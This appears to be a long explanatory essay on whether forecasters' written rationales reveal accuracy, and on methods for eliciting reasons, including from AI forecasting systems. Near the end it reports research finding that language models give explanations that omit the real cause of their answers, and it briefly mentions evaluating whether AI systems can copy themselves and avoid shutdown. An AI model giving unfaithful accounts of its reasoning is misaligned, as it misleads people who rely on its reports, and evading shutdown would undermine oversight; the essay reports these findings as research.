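A white paper author defended the design by pointing out that nobody can objectively measure which scenario fits best, and that asking for the panel's verdict gives the institute something it can score. That is a good reason to ask the question this way, but it doesn't make the answers probabilities. The institute later changed the wording to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

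The critics also disagreed with the institute about the slow scenario. In it, AI can do about half of all freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher. One critic called this close to general intelligence and wanted an option for less progress. The author replied that the "best matching" wording also covered slower progress, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived. A vote for "slow" could therefore come from a panelist who thinks AI is already at the bottom of the scale or from one who thinks it will take decades to get there.

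Murphy and colleagues caught a comparable problem in the third survey before they published the results. They had asked what percentage of weekly lesson time American schoolchildren would spend using AI tutoring or teaching tools. Panelists interpreted the question in opposing ways, so the organisers left it out of their analysis. For instance, two panelists could expect the same classrooms, but one who counted only the time pupils spend with an AI tutor would give a much lower figure than one who also counted lessons in which the teacher uses AI.

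## Whether written reasons add information to the number

Forecasters disagree about whether rationales like the expert panel's are worth writing and reading. They disagree partly about accuracy and partly about what readers need from a forecast.

### The case for numbers alone

Few people who check the chance of rain know how the forecaster worked it out, and they don't need to, because anyone can compare years of stated chances with how often it rained. Forecasts of world events can also be judged and used without written explanations. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) describes a tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. Skill was surprisingly consistent over time, so early scores would have given an organiser a good idea whom to trust later. According to *Forecasting Forecaster Accuracy*, the Good Judgment Project,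 a research group in that tournament, identified its best forecasters and gave their answers more weight. A proper scoring rule also gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe.

Writing explanations also takes time that forecasters could spend on other questions. Readers may believe a bad forecast because the argument for it is fluent.

### The case for reasons

*The Rationale-Shaped Hole at the Heart of Forecasting*, a 2024 essay, argues the opposite, that forecasters' reasons are often worth more than their final numbers and that tournaments throw most of this value away. Its author co-founded FutureSearch, which builds an AI forecasting system designed to show its reasons, and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion. According to the essay, a rationale should contain facts with links to primary sources, reasons, and a model, meaning quantities and a rule for combining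 them. Steinhardt's list of possible gains on MATH is such a model. A reader who thought better selection would add 2 points instead of 8 could subtract 6 from the total.

The essay's evidence is mostly anecdotal. When its author showed executives charts of forecasters' calibration, they would nod and then ask how they were supposed to use the forecasts. Google DeepMind hired forecasters to study dangerous AI capabilities, although Metaculus already had forecasts on the same topics and the company had its own internal prediction market. The author took this as a sign that the company wanted reasons, but it may only have wanted better numbers.

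A stronger argument concerns AI in particular. The essay gives Metaculus forecasters an average squared penalty of 0.182 on AI questions and 0.11 on all questions, where always answering 50% would earn 0.25. If the record on AI is poor, it gives readers less reason to accept a number on trust. (AI questions may also just be harder, in which case the same people would score worse on them without being any less skilled.)

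One of the essay's readers pointed out that reasons also help an organiser combine forecasts. Suppose three advisers each put a 70% chance on a suspect being in a certain house, and the odds were even before anyone looked. If each adviser has separate evidence, the odds multiply:

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^3 \approx 12.7,$$

which is a probability of about 93%. If all three read the same report, the answer is still 70%. The three numbers are identical in both cases, and only the advisers' sources tell them apart.

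Another, more sceptical reader argued that numbers without reasons take little effort to collect and still show when opinion has shifted and where people disagree. An organiser can then see where reasons would be worth collecting. The essay's author thought that showing shifts in opinion was probably the best case for bare numbers, but doubted that they did much beyond satisfying curiosity. Both were discussing how readers use forecasts, while researchers have mostly studied the narrower question of whether the written reasons help to predict who will be right.

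### Sixty patterns in 55,463 rationales

Most of the evidence comes from forecasting tournaments about world politics, which produced thousands of written reasons alongside forecasts with known outcomes. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang et al., 2026) analysed the Good Judgment Project's forecasts in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Rationales were optional, and many of the 424,764 that forecasters left contain no reasoning. The phrase "Affirming prior forecast" appears more than 37,000 times, and the ten most common short phrases account for about 41% of the total. The analysis included each person's first rationale on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words, which left 55,463 rationales with a median length of 35 words.

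They described sixty patterns of reasoning and predicted whether each would go with more or less accurate forecasts. "Statistical reasoning", for example, means using past events or data, perhaps to work out how often similar things have happened. "Simplification bias" means oversimplifying a complicated situation. They then gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, each rationale with its question, rules and forecast, along with all sixty descriptions. The model marked each pattern 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present. Scoring every rationale cost about $400.

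One forecaster gave a 2% chance that six-country talks with North Korea would resume before 2014, because time was running out and its leader hadn't signalled that he would discuss nuclear weapons. The forecaster gave causes but didn't mention how often stalled talks had resumed before. GPT-4o found causal reasoning in 77% of the rationales and statistical reasoning in 19%.

Karvetski and colleagues dropped ten patterns that appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales, including breaking an estimate into parts and testing how far an answer depends on an assumption. These two are close to what the 2024 essay asks for, and Steinhardt did the first for MATH. Ordinary tournament comments can't show whether these methods make forecasts more accurate, because forecasters hardly ever wrote them down.

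### How well the text predicted accuracy

Karvetski and colleagues combined the remaining fifty patterns into one score, using a regression that keeps only the patterns that help to predict accuracy. For a single forecast, they measured accuracy by how much it improved on the crowd,

$$(c-o)^2-(f-o)^2,$$

where $f$ is the forecast, $c$ is the median of up to 11 preceding forecasts on the question, and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who said 20% when the crowd said 40%, about an event that didn't happen, earns 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. For a forecaster, they averaged accuracy over a whole season, and included only people with at least ten questions.

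The rationale scores had a correlation with accuracy of 0.19 for single forecasts and 0.51 for forecasters, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If scores and accuracy both follow bell curves, then of two forecasts picked at random, the one with the higher-scoring rationale is more accurate about 56% of the time. For two forecasters, the figure is about 67%.

An organiser could use rationale scores to discard weak forecasts, but not to find the best ones. When Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by score, the lowest group was 0.13 worse than the crowd and the third-lowest only 0.04 worse. Among the higher-scoring groups, accuracy barely changed.

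GPT-4o saw the forecast as well as the text. The pattern with the largest positive weight was whether the forecast matched the rationale. The largest negative weight for single forecasts was on extreme confidence, and a forecast of 99% may look extremely confident however it is explained. So part of the 0.19 may come from the forecast itself. To find out what the reasons add, a researcher would need to compare this score with one computed from the forecast alone.

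GPT-4o might also have memorized the outcomes of events from 2011 to 2015. Karvetski and colleagues checked this with forecasts on questions that resolved in summer 2025, well after the model's training data ended. The same scoring formula, with its weights unchanged, gave correlations of 0.16 for single forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters. Memorization therefore can't explain much of the original result.

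### Earlier measures

Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, trained a classifier to detect whether a rationale compared the event with a class of similar past events. Making such comparisons was among the strongest correlates of a forecaster's accuracy. When the 2026 study applied that classifier to its own data, the correlation with accuracy was 0.28 for forecasters and no more than 0.03 for single forecasts.

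*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) used comments from Good Judgment Open, the public forecasting site, to train models to tell the most accurate forecasters from the least accurate by their writing alone. The models were right about 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing. That test left out forecasters in the middle, which made it easier. When the comparison was between roughly the top half of all forecasters and the bottom half, the best model was right 65% of the time. A correlation of about 0.45 would produce that figure, so the two studies agree fairly well despite their different measures.

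| Measure of the text | Rationales | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zong and colleagues, world politics | 55,099 | not tested | 65% placed in the correct half |
| Zong and colleagues, company earnings | 16,044 | about 60% classed correctly | not tested |
| Karvetski and colleagues (2022), comparison with similar events | 55,463 | 0.03 at most | 0.28 |
| Karvetski and colleagues (2026), combined score | 55,463 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
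| The same score on questions from 2025 | 42,809 | 0.16 | 0.46 |

The earnings data come from 19 financial analysts who forecast companies' profits per share. Zong and colleagues compared each analyst's good forecasts with that analyst's bad ones, so the results don't depend on some analysts being better than others. The analysts' worse forecasts contained more uncertain language, whereas on Good Judgment Open the better forecasters used more of it. Zong and colleagues suggest that skilled people hedge more in general, but that anyone is more likely to be right when they feel sure. Analysts who hedged more did have slightly smaller errors, but with so few analysts, a correlation of that size (0.24) could easily arise by chance.

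An organiser therefore can't treat "probably" in a comment as a sign of a good or bad forecast without knowing how the forecaster usually writes.

### What readers reward

The worry about persuasive but wrong arguments has some support. In the tournament's last season, forecasters on a parallel platform rated the usefulness of 5,190 of the rationales. Karvetski and colleagues found that the average rating had a correlation of only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast, compared with 0.23 for their own score on the same rationales. Unlike GPT-4o, the raters hadn't seen the forecasts, so they couldn't check whether a number matched its explanation.

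Raters tended to give longer rationales higher ratings. The square root of a rationale's word count had a correlation of 0.62 with its rating and almost none with its accuracy. Raters barely penalized extreme confidence, which was the strongest sign of inaccuracy in the data. They often disagreed, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.33.

Human raters did better in the 2025 data. They scored how much each rationale helped them update their own forecasts, and their ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the language model's score did (0.19 against 0.16). The model's score was still better at identifying accurate forecasters. Length again had a strong effect on ratings, which matters to anyone who pays prizes for rationales, as the Forecasting Research Institute does on its expert panel.

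### What a weak correlation leaves open

Chance limits how high the correlation can go, which helps explain why it is only 0.19 across 55,463 explanations. If an event has a 60% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 60% is exactly right, but one who says 45% will still get the better score 40% of the time. Any measure of reasoning will therefore look weak when judged against a single outcome. Averaging over many questions removes much of this luck, which is largely why the correlation rises to 0.51 for forecasters.

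Past accuracy is also only weakly correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts. When Karvetski and colleagues compared one season with the next, that correlation was 0.13 for a forecaster's earlier record and 0.16 for the text score. For forecasters' average accuracy, the record had the stronger correlation, at 0.70 against 0.55. This supports relying on track records where they exist, but they take weeks or months to build, whereas a rationale is available on the first day. When Zong and colleagues ranked people by the text of their first comment alone, 70% of the top 50 were in the better half of forecasters, compared with 64% when they ranked people by the accuracy of their first forecast.

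The text was less useful for improving the group's forecast. Keeping only the forecasters with the best records or the best average text scores made the combined forecast more accurate, but picking the best individual rationales did little, especially when Karvetski and colleagues took the median forecast, which already limits the effect of extreme forecasts.

These studies measure accuracy relative to other forecasters, so they can't detect one of the main benefits of reading rationales, which is finding errors that most forecasters share. If everyone starts from the same outdated record, as respondents to the 2025 survey did on Cybench, the error doesn't affect their ranking, and no feature of the text that reveals it could predict relative accuracy. Yet a single comment that gave the starting figure could have exposed the error. The studies would also miss a misreading of the question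 if most forecasters shared it.

The sixty patterns also aren't designed to catch factual mistakes. Karvetski and colleagues kept them general so that they would work on any topic. A forecaster who cited a source for an outdated MATH record could earn full marks for relying on facts. This kind of score is a way to judge how people reason, but a reader who knows the subject, or at least looks up the record, still has to check their facts.

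### Whether giving reasons improves the forecast

If writing reasons made people think better, it would be worth organisers requiring them even if nobody read them. The best-known experiments on this used general-knowledge questions. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people are overconfident because they look for evidence that supports an answer they have already chosen. When people listed reasons for and against each of two possible answers before choosing, their confidence matched their accuracy much better. In a second experiment, people chose first and then wrote down a reason. This improved their calibration if the reason was against their choice, but not if it was for it.

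Someone who has just typed 50% and sees a comment box labelled "Please explain your forecast" will usually write a reason in favour of 50%, the kind of reason that didn't help. *Known Unknowns* (2015), a later paper on what determines confidence, cites Koriat and colleagues as evidence that prompting people to consider the alternative can reduce overconfidence. It also mentions another method, appointing a team member to argue the other side.

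The method failed on real predictions in *Insightful or Wishful* (2010). Lawyers stated what they hoped to achieve in their cases and how confident they were. Some also had to list reasons why they might fail, but this did not improve their calibration. That could be because the lawyers, unlike people answering quiz questions, had chosen the goals themselves, were working towards them, and had probably already thought about the weaknesses of their cases. A benchmark forecaster with no connection to an AI company is more like the quiz-taker, while an employee forecasting a score for their own company's model is more like the lawyer.

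Karvetski and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment from the politics tournament. Organisers had randomly assigned some new forecasters to a short course in probability, which taught them to compare events with similar past ones and to avoid common errors such as overconfidence. The 214 trained forecasters wrote longer rationales than the 199 untrained ones (42.5 words against 29) and used more statistics and facts, but the two groups were almost equally accurate. The trained group did better in the first of the three seasons studied, but by a margin that chance could explain.

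The course taught people to write like good forecasters without clearly making them more accurate. The writing patterns may therefore be signs of existing skill more than techniques that produce it. But with about 200 people in each group, the experiment could have missed an improvement of up to about a fifth of a standard deviation. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* lists such training among the main predictors of accuracy in the first two years, along with working in teams that discussed their rationales.

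Forecasters who wrote at least ten rationales in a season were also slightly more accurate, beating the average forecaster on the same questions by 0.13 standard deviations. But they chose to write rationales, and may have been more careful in other ways. None of the tournament studies tested the effect of writing directly by randomly assigning forecasters to give a number alone, a number with a reason for it, or a number with a reason it might be wrong.

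### From world politics to benchmark scores

The 2025 data are the best evidence that these findings apply beyond yes-or-no questions. Forecasters gave a median and two quartiles for a quantity, as members of the expert panel do for FrontierMath, and the text score worked almost as well as before. Company earnings are also more like benchmark scores than wars and treaties are, since earnings and scores are both numbers published by a known date. Zong and colleagues found a weaker signal in earnings forecasts than in political ones, though they were comparing forecasts by the same person, which is harder.

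Comparing an event with similar past ones may carry over less well to benchmarks. In politics, the comparison often shows that things stay as they are, as with the North Korean talks. On benchmarks, the result depends much more on which past cases a forecaster picks. In 2021, someone who compared MATH with earlier language tests would have expected a jump, while someone who compared AI with 75 years of disappointed predictions would have expected little change. Both rationales would count as statistical reasoning, and a general score wouldn't separate the useful comparison from the misleading one.

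Benchmark forecasters also answer too few questions for a reliable average. The 0.51 correlation comes from people who each answered at least ten questions on many unrelated subjects. The 2025 survey had only five benchmarks, and a single strong model can raise the scores on all of them. An organiser's task is therefore closer to judging a single forecast, where the text score and a track record were both weak guides. A good record on world politics may not help either, since superforecasters did worse than AI experts on the benchmark questions in the persuasion tournament.

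However, readers can check a rationale about a benchmark more easily than one about politics. They can look up the record score on a test, the rules for resolving the question and the highest possible score, whereas nobody outside the North Korean government could verify what its leader was willing to discuss.

The comparison could soon be tested directly instead of by analogy. The Forecasting Research Institute, where several of the 2026 study's researchers work, has thousands of rationales from its expert panel and is resolving the questions year by year. It could score those rationales as the study did and add patterns that matter for benchmarks, such as whether the forecaster states the current record correctly.

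## Ways of asking forecasters for their reasons

Most of the rationales in those studies came from an open text box beside the forecast. Organisers can also pay for long write-ups, interview forecasters, run groups of forecasters through several rounds, or ask narrower questions about parts of the forecast. AI forecasting systems can produce explanations on request. These methods elicit different information and have different weaknesses.

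### The text box

A text box takes almost no effort to add, and it lets forecasters raise points that the organisers wouldn't have thought to ask about. In the 2025 survey, for example, respondents brought up whether companies would keep high hacking scores to themselves, although the survey had no question about it.

The weakness of a comment box is that forecasters decide what to explain. Two thirds of that survey's comments on company revenue were too vague to show how the forecaster had read the question. Making the box compulsory, as the expert panel does, produces more text, but forecasters still choose the topic, and they will usually defend the median and ignore the ends of the range. It also leaves more of the work to the reader. A few dozen comments take an afternoon to read, while the panel's rationales would take weeks.

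A follow-up question such as "Which score did you start from?" would clarify many of these comments. Forecasters can answer this in seconds, but only if the organiser asks while they still remember. Few organisers of large surveys have the staff to do this.

### Prizes for write-ups

In February and March 2022, Lifland and a colleague offered prizes for longer public explanations of forecasts on 25 Metaculus questions they had chosen, and gave their own forecasts as a starting point. According to *Impactful Forecasting Prize results and reflections*, they hoped for 100 submissions from 25 people and received 13 from 8. The quality was higher than they expected, and they suspected that people had either worked hard for a prize or not entered. They had also publicised the contest late, and many forecasters were busy with the war in Ukraine.

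The four winners shared $4,000. One wrote about whether synthetic biological weapons would infect 100 people by 2030. He considered non-state groups, accidents in state programmes and deliberate use by states separately, and noticed that a pathogen made by selective breeding wouldn't count as synthetic under the rules. Lifland lowered his forecast from 41% to 35%. Another winner argued that scientists were much more pessimistic than a few companies about the cost of capturing carbon dioxide, and Lifland moved his median date for cheap carbon capture from 2039 to 2055.

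The organisers had planned to judge entries mostly by how far they changed the judge's forecast, but on reading them saw that this rewarded one-sided arguments. The top winner, RyanBeck, raised another problem: he felt he had little to contribute because his forecasts were close to the organisers' on most of the questions he had looked at. A contest with this rule would attract people who disagree with the judge and discourage those who could explain why the judge was right.

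The organisers switched to three criteria with roughly equal weight: how much the entry improved the judge's forecast, how much firmer it made the forecast, and how useful it would be to later forecasters. RyanBeck's entry, on whether genetic engineering would raise IQ by 10 points by 2050, moved Lifland only from 56% to 50%, but left him much less likely to change his mind again. An entry that gave good grounds for a narrow range in a benchmark forecast would be valuable in the same way.

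The essay was long and won a prize, but one round of questions in the discussion afterwards exposed an ambiguous word and a missing scenario. The judge couldn't see how RyanBeck could give both an 80% chance that genetic prediction would reach "saturation" at 40% predictive power and a 30% chance that it would reach 80%. RyanBeck replied that by saturation he meant the most that current approaches could achieve, and that better approaches might go further. He also admitted that he had forgotten iterated embryo selection, another possible route to the outcome.

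GiveWell, which recommends charities, judged comments on its own forecasts differently. *Winners of the Forecast with GiveWell series* reports that three researchers read each comment without the commenter's name and gave up to 10 points each for clarity, reasoning and impact. Hiding names stops judges from rewarding reputation but doesn't reduce their preference for long comments. Prizes can produce a few excellent arguments, but an organiser can't learn from eight entrants what hundreds of forecasters were thinking.

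### Dan Mayland's account of two forecasts

A forecaster who talks at length can describe which facts they looked up, how they used them, and what they considered but dropped. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster and co-author of the expert panel's research, did this in an interview with the Forecasting Research Institute, where he recalled forecasts he had already made.

In one question, the organisers asked the panel what percentage of American ride-hailing trips would be in self-driving vehicles in 2027 and 2030. The vehicles had to qualify for Level 4 of an industry scale, meaning they drive without human help within set conditions. Mayland began by checking that he understood "ride-hailing" as the organisers did. He also considered whether Level 4 might be redefined before 2030, and decided it probably wouldn't be.

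Next he considered the organisers' baseline, 0.27% of trips in the last quarter of 2024. The figure covered only Waymo, which publishes good data. He wondered whether Tesla, Uber and Lyft would be as open, because a resolver who couldn't count their trips might reach a different answer. Then he read about Waymo's history and how quickly other technologies had spread. New technologies often spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and he judged self-driving cars to be at the start of the quick part. Waymo's figures and a Goldman Sachs analysis suggested the share was doubling each year.

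Finally, he did a pre-mortem, imagining that his forecast had failed and asking why. His number might be too low if regulators were lenient and Tesla turned its existing cars into robotaxis, or too high if an accident led to stricter rules. He settled on 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030.

Readers can check how he got there:

$$0.27 \times 2^3 = 2.16 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.27 \times 2^6 = 17.28.$$

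Mayland's medians are the baseline doubled once a year, with no adjustment for regulation, accidents or Tesla. The median expert forecast for 2027 was 7.3%, which is about what tripling the baseline once a year would give ($0.27 \times 3^3 = 7.29$). The disagreement therefore amounts to whether the share will double or triple each year, although individual experts may not have reasoned that way. Mayland explained that he gave more weight to regulation and to the difficulty of building things in the real world. That may be why he didn't forecast faster growth, but the growth rate is easier for others to check. A share of about 1.1% in 2026 would match his forecast, while about 2.4% would match the experts'.

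Mayland also said that one year without growth would change his forecast dramatically. Under his method, it would lower the 2030 figure to 8.6%. The interviewer asked only for medians, so readers can't tell whether he widened his range to allow for that possibility.

His other example was the panel's question about AI helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem. As he read the question, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, must accept the solution, and its rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. A solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by 2027, so he gave 2% for that date. The median expert gave 10%, which is hard to defend if he read the rules correctly. OpenAI's September 2026 claim could count by 2030 but not by 2027.

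Mayland gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median. The remark by Google DeepMind's chief executive that a solution was close influenced him most. He treated this as a question of whether the chief executive was serious, and described his own job as being "a bullshit filter, essentially". He also said that the Clay institute took seven years to recognise the one solution it has accepted. Another seven-year wait would rule out any solution published after 2023, so his 40% depends on a much faster decision. The interviewer didn't ask why he expected one.

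An interview allows follow-up questions like that, but the interviewer can also add ideas to the forecaster's account. When the interviewer asked whether progress on mathematical benchmarks was a useful comparison, Mayland said he didn't know. Readers can't tell whether he had thought about benchmarks when he made the forecast or only when the interviewer mentioned them. Interviews take perhaps an hour each, plus transcription, and one superforecaster whose forecast is twice the median can't represent the panel.

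### Whether people know why they chose a number

A more basic objection applies to every method that relies on forecasters' own accounts. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often can't observe the causes of their judgements. In one experiment, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right several times as often as the one on the far left. They said they chose it for its quality. Nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often work out a plausible cause, much as an outside observer would.

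A benchmark forecaster who had anchored on a displayed record might likewise write, quite sincerely, that benchmarks tend to level off.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the reliability of a report depends on when and how somebody asks for it. People who think aloud during a task report what they are attending to at that moment. This may slow them down, but it usually leaves the steps of the task unchanged. If somebody asks them later, or asks why they did something, they have to remember or infer, and are more likely to make mistakes. The shoppers had to explain a choice after making it, so their reports were more prone to error.

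An organiser could apply this by recording forecasters as they work and asking them to say whatever they are thinking, without justifying it. A recording of Mayland would have shown whether he chose doubling before or after he started worrying about regulation. The method suits benchmark forecasts fairly well because people do much of the work in conscious steps, such as looking up a record or multiplying by a growth rate.

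The reply doesn't cover influences that people never notice. A shopper speaking aloud would probably still not have said, "I like this one because it is on the right." Only showing different record scores to different groups of forecasters would reveal how the displayed record influences their forecasts.

How much the objection matters depends on what the reader wants to do. Doubling 0.27% three times gives 2.16% regardless of why Mayland preferred doubling, so a reader can judge the argument without knowing what led him to it. But a reader who wants to predict whether he will change his forecast after an accident needs to know what actually influenced him.

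### Groups that answer in rounds

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method, in which forecasters respond to each other's reasons without meeting. In *Experiments in Group Prediction*, Dalkey (1968) describes three features of the method: group members don't know who gave which opinion, organisers send back a summary after each round, and a statistic such as the median represents the group's answer.

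Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, described a version with four questionnaires. For a benchmark question, it would work roughly as follows.

1. Everyone gives a forecast.
2. The organiser reports the median and the range holding the middle half of the answers, say 50% and 40% to 60%. Anyone outside that range must either revise their forecast or defend it.
3. The organiser circulates these defences without names. People reconsider, and those who still disagree with the outliers can say why.
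4. The organiser circulates the counterarguments, and everyone gives a final forecast. The median becomes the group's answer.

Unlike a text box, the method draws out the arguments for unusual forecasts and replies to them. But forecasters in the middle, such as Ruth and Omar, who both said 50%, never have to explain their forecasts.

People outside the range can also avoid writing a defence by moving inside it. Dalkey found that opinions usually converged strongly from round to round, and some of that convergence could come from people avoiding the extra work. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, fit at most for informal exploration. Reading other people's reasons seems manageable, since Belton, Wright and colleagues (2023) found no evidence that exchanging rationales overloaded or discouraged participants in groups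 of up to 19.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a later relative of Delphi that adds open discussion. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes how to run it, with examples from conservation. Each expert first investigates the question alone and gives a private estimate. The organiser shows the group a chart of everyone's answers under code names, and a facilitator leads a discussion, asking questions such as what could make the true value high or low. Everyone then gives a second private estimate, and the organiser averages these. The discussion is meant to bring out different interpretations of the question and let experts share evidence, and they don't have to agree.

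For a quantity, the organiser asks for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident the expert is, between 50% and 100%, that the truth lies between the two extremes. Asking for the extremes first keeps people from anchoring on their best guess. The organiser then converts everyone's range to the same confidence level. If an expert gives 40, 70, a best guess of 50 and 60% confidence, the 80% range is

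$$50-(50-40)\times\tfrac{80}{60}=36.7 \quad\text{to}\quad 50+(70-50)\times\tfrac{80}{60}=76.7.$$

Stretching each side as if it followed a bell curve gives a wider range, about 35 to 80. Hemming and colleagues prefer the simple rule because it is easy to explain, and because experts can correct their ranges in the second round.

In one exercise, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one answered 0.50 or less, but a single huge estimate raised the group's average to 10.16. After a discussion, that expert and two others changed their answers, and the average fell to 0.32. The true density was 0.14. The outlier would have had little effect on a median, but the organiser would have had less reason to ask about it.

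Discussion can also bring out different ideas of how something works. According to *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, the dialogue can "reveal alternative causal models which require further investigation". For Ruth and Omar, that would mean discovering that only one of them cared about the training method.

IDEA takes much more work than a survey. Hemming and colleagues allow two weeks to four months for preparation, and two to six weeks for a group of 10 to 20 people to answer up to 30 questions. Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, found video calls a good compromise for doctors designing drug trials, because meeting in person required flights and hotels, and experts tend to take less interest in exchanges by email.

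Hemming and colleagues also recommend holding back background data until people have made their first estimates, so that they don't anchor on it. For benchmarks this is a difficult choice. A wrong record for Cybench misled respondents to the 2025 survey, and withholding it would have prevented this. But in the 2022 tournament many superforecasters seem not to have known the latest MATH record, and supplying it would have helped them.

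### Splitting the forecast into drivers

An organiser can also ask for the pieces of a forecast and combine them. Suppose a benchmark stands at 30%. A forecaster gives an 80% chance that some developer will train a model for the test, and even odds that a new method will work if they do. She expects 65% if it works, 40% if it doesn't, and 32% if nobody tries. Her average expected score is

$$0.8\times(0.5\times65+0.5\times40)+0.2\times32=48.4.$$

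A reader who is certain that a developer will try can replace 0.8 with 1 and get 52.5, and a reader who halves the method's chance of working gets 43.4. Once the year ends, the forecaster can find out which part of the forecast she got wrong, as Steinhardt did with his list of possible gains on MATH.

The pieces give an average, but most organisers ask for a median. Here the median is 40, because she gives a 60% chance to a score of 40 or less. If she reports these pieces and a median of 48, the organiser knows that she has either confused the median with the average or doesn't fully believe her own breakdown.

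Splitting a forecast into parts goes wrong when someone leaves out a part, as RyanBeck did with embryo selection, or multiplies linked probabilities as if they were independent. Four conditions with a 50% chance each have about a 6% chance of all coming true if they are independent, but a 50% chance if a common cause makes them all succeed or fail together. Asking forecasters for the chance of each condition, assuming the earlier ones have come true, avoids the second error.

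### Questions that locate cruxes

Conditional questions ask what someone would forecast if a particular event happened. They identify cruxes directly, because the organiser can compare the forecasts for each answer. If an event has probability $p$, and the person's average expected score would be $a$ if it happened and $b$ if it didn't, learning the answer will move their forecast by an average of

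$$2p(1-p)\,|a-b|.$$

For Omar and the training method, this is $2\times0.5\times0.5\times30$, or 15 points. An event with a 2% chance of happening and a difference of 40 points would move the forecast by only 1.6 points on average. Forecasters asked what would change their minds tend to think of dramatic events like that one, from which they will probably learn nothing by the deadline.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* (2024) describes an interview method for finding the events that would most change a forecast. An interviewer asks which event in the next few years would most change the person's answer to a larger question, has them assume that it did or didn't happen, and asks again from there. Each answer adds a branch to a tree. Interviews with 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters produced 75 questions relevant to whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.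 Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts. By their forecasts, the questions for 2030 were on average about nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. However, this result rests on only eight people, who may be wrong about what would change their minds.

For a benchmark, the tree could be short. A forecaster might say that a score above 45% by June would raise her median for December to 65%. The next branch would split on whether that score came from a generally better model or from special training. If she expected further gains only from the better model, the interviewer would have found a crux that an ordinary rationale could easily leave out.

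Some disagreements have no useful near-term crux. In the institute's adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptics gave 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best questions was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point. Disputes about next year's benchmark scores should be easier to narrow, because the scores will be known sooner.

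An answer to a conditional question doesn't establish that the event causes the change. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of an election. The economy may be likelier to do badly if the opposition wins, because a bad economy helps the opposition win. Similarly, a forecaster might expect a higher score if a company raises a lot of money, because the funding would suggest that investors had seen a strong unreleased model. A reader can use the conditional forecast to update on news of the funding, but somebody deciding whether to fund the company would need to know how the money itself would affect the score.

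### AI forecasters and their reasons

AI systems now rival strong human forecasters on general questions, and they write explanations quickly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems on Metaculus by an average of 0.26 points a question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. An AI won the site's summer contest, the Metaculus Cup, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* in the Hindustan Times.

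In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It gave 7%, with four main reasons and 212 sources, in five minutes and for $8. The reasons were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, the project Alexander had in mind was years from a product, people might not bother with preventive treatment, and nobody measures colds well enough to confirm a halving. Another company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. FutureSearch's last reason concerns how the question would resolve, and a reader who saw only the 7% might attribute it entirely to biology.

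A language model's explanation of its forecast depends partly on the developer's prompt. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus tells its own systems that, before giving a probability, they should write down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how each outcome could come about. Because a model writes in sequence, these reasons can affect its probability, whereas most survey forms let people enter the number first. In the same prompt, Metaculus also tells them that "the world changes slowly most of the time", which is useful advice for questions about treaties but poor advice for new benchmarks. If a model's explanation relies on the status quo, that may be because of this instruction.

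A fluent explanation is weak evidence of how a forecaster arrived at a number. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave language models worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern, much like the shoppers' accounts of the stockings. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) collected AI forecasts for the 2026 football World Cup and distinguished the short rationale published with each forecast from the model's private reasoning.

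Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that nobody has established whether the leading systems forecast independently or mainly aggregate market prices. A system that mainly aggregated prices could still write several paragraphs of reasons about politics or biology.

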